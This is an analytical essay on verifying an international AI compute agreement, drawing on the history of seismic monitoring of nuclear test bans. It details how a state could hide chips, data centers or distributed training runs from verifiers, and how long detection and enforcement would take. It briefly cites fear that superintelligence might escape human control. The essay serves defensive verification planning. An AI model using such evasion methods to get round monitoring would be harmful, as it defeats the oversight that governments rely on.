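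The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It did not provide for inspections. To win the support of American military leaders, President Kennedy backed an extensive program of underground testing. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

### Vela's late answer

Before the Vela program, the US government spent about $0.7 million a year on pure seismology. The Berkner panel recommended raising this to about $18 million, and Congress provided the money. Vela set up about 125 standard seismic stations around the world, and the much better data helped seismologists find a more reliable way to tell explosions from earthquakes. When an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake's surface waves are about six times larger.

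Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a ban as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. They also revisit Romney's 1959 estimate to Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s the number was about zero, but no comprehensive treaty followed for more than two decades.

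### A dispute that measurements did help to settle

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. It was not ratified for another 16 years. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, it was stuck in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating.

Much of the argument came down to geology. The rock beneath the Nevada test site is hot and absorbs seismic energy, while the rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and transmits it well. Richards and Zavales give formulas relating magnitude *m* to yield *Y* in kilotons at the two sites:

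$$m_{\text{Nevada}} = 3.92 + 0.81\log_{10} Y \qquad m_{\text{Kazakhstan}} = 4.45 + 0.75\log_{10} Y$$

A legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula without correcting for the rock would estimate the yield at about 470 kilotons, a flagrant violation. American analysts knew they had to make a correction, but they disagreed about its size. In 1987 the Reagan administration called several Soviet tests a "likely violation" of the treaty.

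The first step came in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site. One station clearly recorded a ten-ton chemical explosion from 255 kilometers away. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each placed a cable in the ground near the other country's bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it. This gave the yield without relying on distant seismometers, and it also showed how the rock at each site affected seismic readings.

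In 1990 the two governments agreed on new verification rules, and the Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0. The measurements were not the only reason, since the Cold War was ending. But they helped because the two sides were arguing about a quantity they could measure together, and because the treaty did not require anyone to prove that no small tests had happened.

### The comprehensive ban

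Countries agreed on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against, short of the two-thirds it needed. The Federation of American Scientists, which supported the treaty, reports that many senators thought to be undecided had already made up their minds. Only one witness, a CIA official in a closed session, testified specifically about verification. The physicist Sidney Drell told the senators that the treaty could be "effectively verified". Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment a few years earlier, which made independent technical review harder.

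A National Academies study in 2002 concluded that a state could not confidently hide an underground test larger than one or two kilotons. The Academies' 2012 study found that detection had improved greatly since then. The Senate has not voted on the treaty again.

### Moving the goalposts, or counting a real flaw?

It is partly true that opponents of a ban raised the standard whenever detection improved, but also that decoupling was a real flaw in verification that honest analysts had to take into account. Some signs help to tell which explanation fits a particular critic.

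Critics who state their standard before a test risk having the result meet it, and some critics never stated one. **Seismic verification of underground explosions** calls a verifiable comprehensive ban "a contradiction in terms", since no technology can rule out very small explosions with absolute certainty. That is true, but no experiment could satisfy someone who requires absolute certainty, so Sterling and Vela could not have changed that person's mind.

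Another way to tell whether an objection is really about verification is to see if it goes away when the verification problem is solved. Teller had warned about secret underground tests, but he also opposed the 1963 treaty, which allowed them. He wanted to test in the atmosphere to study the effects of weapons, so better seismology could not have won him over. By contrast, most senators who had worried about the threshold treaty accepted it once they had the new verification rules.

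The direction of the errors is weaker evidence. Romney overestimated the number of earthquakes and the yield corresponding to a given magnitude, and he underestimated what a network could detect. All three errors made a ban look harder to verify. But the optimists made errors too. In early 1958 a panel under Bethe concluded that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect tests of one or two kilotons. The first-movement method everyone in Geneva relied on turned out to be very unreliable, because background noise often hides the start of the signal.

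The best evidence that the concern about hidden tests was sincere is that people raised it against their own interests. Bethe wanted a ban but still told the Soviets about decoupling, which muffles a test by setting it off in a big hole. The US government also cut its demand from 20 inspections to seven as the data improved. Decoupling did limit what could be verified under a ban, probably somewhere below a kiloton or two. But the claims that far larger tests could be hidden should have faded as the evidence came in.

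### A tremor in 2020

The dispute returned in February 2026, when the US official Thomas DiNanno accused China of a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and of using decoupling to hide its testing. He also said China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). China's Foreign Ministry called the claims "outright lies" (Michigan Public, 2026).

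The CTBTO (2026), which runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring network, confirmed that it had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart that day. Its network can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more. These events were far smaller, so the CTBTO could not determine their cause from the data. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the Chinese site's northern tunnels from before and after that day and saw no significant change. They add that a test could have happened elsewhere on the site.

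Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur suitable for decoupling because it is in a salt lake, but the National Research Council lists it among the test sites without thick enough salt. If the council is right, a Chinese test there would have had to use hard rock, where decoupling is less effective.

Decoupling makes an accusation like this very hard to refute, because a hidden test and a small earthquake would both produce a faint signal. The treaty's on-site inspections could help, but they can't begin until it enters into force, which requires ratification by nine more countries, including the United States and China. The United States is still trying to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, and on September 30, 2026, it set off chemical explosives underground for that purpose, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*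 (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the experiment as an imitation of a decoupled test.

### When better monitoring invites more demands

Daley expects AI verification to go through a similar dispute, with the extra difficulty that better monitoring would also reveal more secrets. A series of simple compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers to estimate when the next model is due. That would feed the cycle described earlier, in which fear of spying leads to doubt and then to stricter demands. Daley warns that some of these demands will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements", so on this account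 better monitoring can make agreement less likely.

The test ban supports only part of this argument. Better seismology reduced the number of inspections the United States wanted, because seismometers outside the Soviet Union could do more of the monitoring. Seismic waves also reveal little about a bomb beyond its location and approximate yield. Records of what a chip has computed can reveal much more, so the danger Daley describes should be greater if a treaty uses detailed activity logs than if it uses a count of chips.

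Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. A monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Testers would have to measure what leaks after many questions and what leaks when a rival combines the answers with other data. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says nobody has shown that this would work for a whole treaty against a hostile state.

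Daley also wants joint testing to begin before governments commit to positions. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the comprehensive treaty's monitoring system. AI is developing too fast for a process that long, so he proposes short rounds of tests that could start unofficially. The 1986 seismic stations are an encouraging example, since private scientists had them running two years before the governments ran their own joint experiment.

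## Undeclared computing and the step from detection to enforcement

Sensors, network taps and reruns work only on chips the verifier knows about, so a state that wants to break the example agreement may prefer to train its model on hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. They expect hidden chips to be the first part of the problem to become unmanageable as violations require less computing.

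### Counting chips from the factory

A verifier can start by estimating how many AI chips the world's factories have made, subtracting those that inspectors have counted or owners have scrapped, and looking for the rest. This is easier because the supply chain is concentrated. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), and only three companies make the fast memory that these chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

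Existing records of who owns AI chips are good but incomplete. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch's catalog of large data centers accounts for just 15% of the chips.

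The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. It has proposed a US–Chinese deal called Plan A, under which the two governments would search for chips using company sales records. The group estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million chips would still be about 300,000.

Smuggled chips are especially likely to be missing from a declaration. In September, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reported that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that reached China or Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 a chip, the two findings together come to only about 500 chips. C4ADS says its count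 almost certainly understates the true number, because it includes only chips named in the documents it could find. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

Ownership can add a lot of uncertainty. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, which would buy about 150,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. C4ADS found that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China. That doesn't show that the hardware went there, but a verifier would want to see the chips.

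Nvidia's and TSMC's records don't cover chips made in Chinese factories. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each was only half as fast as an H100, that many would equal 100,000 H100s, and China has been trying to expand production. The verifier would therefore need inspectors inside Chinese chip factories. Several of the proposals include such inspections, but they would expose some of China's most sensitive industrial secrets.

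### Looking for the building

A large data center is hard to disguise because nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts. It could fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it would need cooling equipment that normally serves much larger buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searches satellite images for such signs. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones.

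Below that size, the signs soon disappear. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same type of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody is hiding them, but can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state is hiding them.

Electricity records might expose a disguised data center, since data centers draw power steadily day and night. But so do refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines, and some American mines use up to 500 megawatts. A state could also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and point out that some aircraft carriers have reactors with roughly that output.

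In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a country could hide data centers under the sea. One Chinese company, Highlander, already runs small commercial data centers there, where cooling is easy and heat-sensing satellites probably couldn't detect them. But large training runs like Llama 3's need frequent hands-on repairs, which technicians can't make inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. Building the site would also require pressure vessels from a few known shipyards and some of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, which other countries can track. Teague and colleagues consider an underground site or a disguised factory more likely.

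Baker and colleagues also suggest asking the suppliers of specialized data center equipment where they delivered it, and searching declared data centers for hidden rooms. Both checks would probably work best before the secret site is running, when the prover still has to buy equipment and move chips.

People may notice undeclared projects that satellites miss. Scher and Thiergart rate human intelligence, such as spies, whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible within a year. As an invented example, suppose 500 people know about a project and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per month of alerting the verifier. The chance that at least one does so within two years is 70%. If only 50 people know, it falls to 11%. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that covert AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programs because it needs relatively few chips and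 nothing else with a large physical footprint.

### How long a hidden run would take

Arms controllers use the word *breakout* for a dash to a forbidden capability. For the example agreement, the time it takes is

$$\text{days} = \frac{C}{N \times r \times 86{,}400}$$

where *C* is the number of operations in the run, *N* is the number of hidden chips, *r* is the number of operations each chip performs per second, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. With the H100 rate used throughout, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days.

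| Hidden H100s | Power, at Teague's 1.5 kilowatts per chip | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Time if algorithms need half the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts | 8 years | 4 years |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 289 days | 145 days |
| 30,000 | 45 megawatts | 96 days | 48 days |
| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | 29 days | 14 days |
| 300,000 | 450 megawatts | 10 days | 5 days |

The table assumes that the chips all work together without interruption and that the developer has already tested the code. A secret project might do worse, since it can't easily get help from Nvidia's engineers. If its chips ran half as efficiently, all the times in the table would double.

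Even the optimistic estimate for Plan A leaves ten times as many chips unaccounted for as a three-month training run would need, so chip accounting alone can't enforce a limit of 10²⁶ operations. But the missing chips probably mostly belong to many different owners. A cheater would have to bring 30,000 of them together, and satellites, power records or informers could reveal the project.

### Better algorithms

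Better algorithms would weaken the agreement more than the last column of the table shows. If a model that used to take 10²⁶ operations to train now takes 5 × 10²⁵, a state can train it below the threshold without hiding or declaring anything.

Smaller sites could soon do training that now requires larger ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, in about 13 months a site with 10,000 chips, roughly the smallest that satellites reliably find, could do in three months what 30,000 chips can do in the same time today. Chips are also improving, and Scher and Thiergart cite growth of about 1.6 times a year in performance per watt. In three years, a 10-megawatt building could therefore do about four times as much computing.

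Governments could respond by lowering the threshold, but smaller runs are easier to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft halt by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. About 300 H100s, which would fit in three containers, could reach that limit in three months. The earlier argument that a halt needs only crude verification therefore applies only to large, visible data centers. The low limit does give a margin of safety, since a run slightly above it would be far smaller than today's biggest runs.

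Supporters of Plan A argue instead that a covert project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open projects, as Rodriguez and Cox write in their summary of the plan. In a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, one participant cites a median estimate that a secret project might have 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of detection. That would be enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in two days. Another participant replies that "algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't," so the open projects would have the same algorithms and far more chips.

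This is a good reply if the danger is that one state gets ahead of another. It doesn't help if the danger is something a model can do regardless of what rival models can do, such as helping to design a biological weapon. To address that, governments would have to slow progress in the algorithms themselves. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit some research. They think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they admit that new methods could weaken it.

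AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, where they could read messages, work logs and code. They could check the jobs that use the most computing power to see whether AI systems are doing AI research. This would catch a company that kept its best work in its own offices, but not a government that moved a small team elsewhere. Inspectors might still notice if several leading researchers stopped coming to work.

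### Training spread over many sites

A cheater could avoid building a conspicuous site by dividing the 30,000 chips among 300 containers. Newer methods let chips that train a model together exchange data less often. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines spread across three continents. The model was trained on a trillion tokens, which works out to about 6 × 10²² operations. This shows that the method works at about 1/1,700 of the treaty threshold.

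A state with its own fiber between sites could probably do much better than volunteers on the public internet. But if each of 300 sites had only a 1% chance of discovery, independent of the others, the verifier would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding one container with a fast link to somewhere else could then lead the verifier to the rest. Chips missing from the sales records would also still be missing after being spread out, which is a good reason to track chips as well as buildings.

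Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, is harder to police because it is mostly inference and needs little communication. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* notes that a developer could do most of it on declared chips and only a small part on hidden ones. The hidden site could then be much smaller than the table suggests. This is one reason MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods recommends early work on secure chips and trusted computers, since indirect checks are hard to keep effective as algorithms improve and training becomes more distributed. Limits on what can leave a declared data center would also help, because the hidden chips would need the results of the declared work.

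### From an alarm to an agreed finding

A government uses verification to find out that something is wrong, and must then decide how to enforce the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave the response to others. In *AI 2040*, a critic of Plan A objects to a similar gap, saying that the plan has a lot of detail about making computing visible but no decision procedures.

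Suppose a satellite spots unexplained cooling equipment at a factory on the first day of a secret run. The durations in this table are invented and are short by diplomatic standards.

| Step | What has to happen | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Analysts compare the image with power records and other intelligence | 7 |
| Investigation | The host admits inspectors, who examine the site | 14 |
| Attribution | Inspectors establish who ran the chips, on whose orders, and for what | 10 |
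| Agreed finding | The parties or an international body decide that it was a violation | 21 |
| Response | Governments choose a penalty and put it into effect | 14 |
| Total | | 66 |

A run on 30,000 H100s takes 96 days, so the response would arrive in time only if the alarm came within the first month. It would be too late for a run on 100,000 H100s, or for one on 30,000 with algorithms that need half the computation.

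Real cases have taken much longer. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA's board formally found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005, and the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. The United States made its accusation about the tremor at Lop Nur more than five years after the event, and it and China still disagree about what happened.

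The verifier gains the most time by finding the site before training starts. Building a 150-megawatt data center takes far longer than 29 days, and a hidden site is most visible during construction. The parties can also settle some decisions in advance, for example by agreeing that a host who doesn't admit inspectors within three days has broken the treaty. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly recommends agreeing on warning signs and enforceable brakes. But automatic penalties make false alarms much more dangerous, so governments should attach them only to violations that are easy to establish, such as refusing to let inspectors in.

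### Whether anyone can compel a great power

Governments could publish the evidence, cut off supplies of chips and chipmaking equipment, or restrict other trade. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that the United States should be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to bring China into a mutual deal. The same restrictions could presumably punish a violation. Plan A would place each side's newest computers where the other side could reach them if the deal collapsed. Governments could also sabotage the secret site or attack it militarily. Teague and colleagues note that deterring a rival this way, even without a treaty, requires knowing where its computers are.

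Skeptics reply that none of this will force the United States or China to do anything it strongly opposes. Both have nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council, and both can retaliate against economic pressure. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries depend on. In September 2026, American officials were still trying to get shipments back to appropriate levels (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Salib himself says that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

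The skeptics are right about compulsion, but arms control between great powers has rarely depended on it. Each side complies because it wants the other to comply and expects the other to stop if it cheats itself. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and, when Russia didn't return to compliance, left the treaty in 2019. No international court punished Russia, but it lost the treaty's limits on American missiles. Wagman likewise argues that restraint on AI is rational when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained, even if neither trusts the other.

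Matching withdrawal could also be fast, because a state doesn't need its rival's consent or an agreed finding to start its own run. A state with a million H100s ready could reach 10²⁶ operations in three days. If it discovered on day 20 that its rival was training on 100,000 hidden chips, it could still finish first. The threat of withdrawal is credible only if the state keeps its chips, code, data and staff ready, which is easy under the example agreement but harder after a long halt.

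The threat is much weaker if both governments fear the technology more than each other. A state that signed a halt because it thought superintelligence might escape human control would gain little by racing to build it too. AI Frontiers expects that shared fear to make China willing to accept mutual inspections if the United States slows down first. The fear might also discourage cheating, but if one state cheated anyway, the other could rely only on the remaining penalties.

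### Whether the two countries could test together

American and Chinese officials could test equipment jointly long before they agreed on any of this. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November, where they could discuss this. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). IFP, an American think tank, recommends using them to prepare verification measures.

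There has been little progress since then. When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but an inspector could hardly check that promise. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month.

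The United States also tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted this among the strains on the relationship. The limits could also hinder a joint trial, because experts from both sides would need to take apart the same chips, and American law may not allow the newest ones into a Chinese laboratory. Older chips or a site in a third country would be enough for a first test.

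Chinese and Western researchers are already working together. Shih and colleagues, a group that includes both, discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust. A small unofficial trial, like the seismic stations that private scientists set up in 1986, would be a natural next step. It could start with a single rack of chips that Chinese laboratories already own, and the two sides could take turns trying to cheat.
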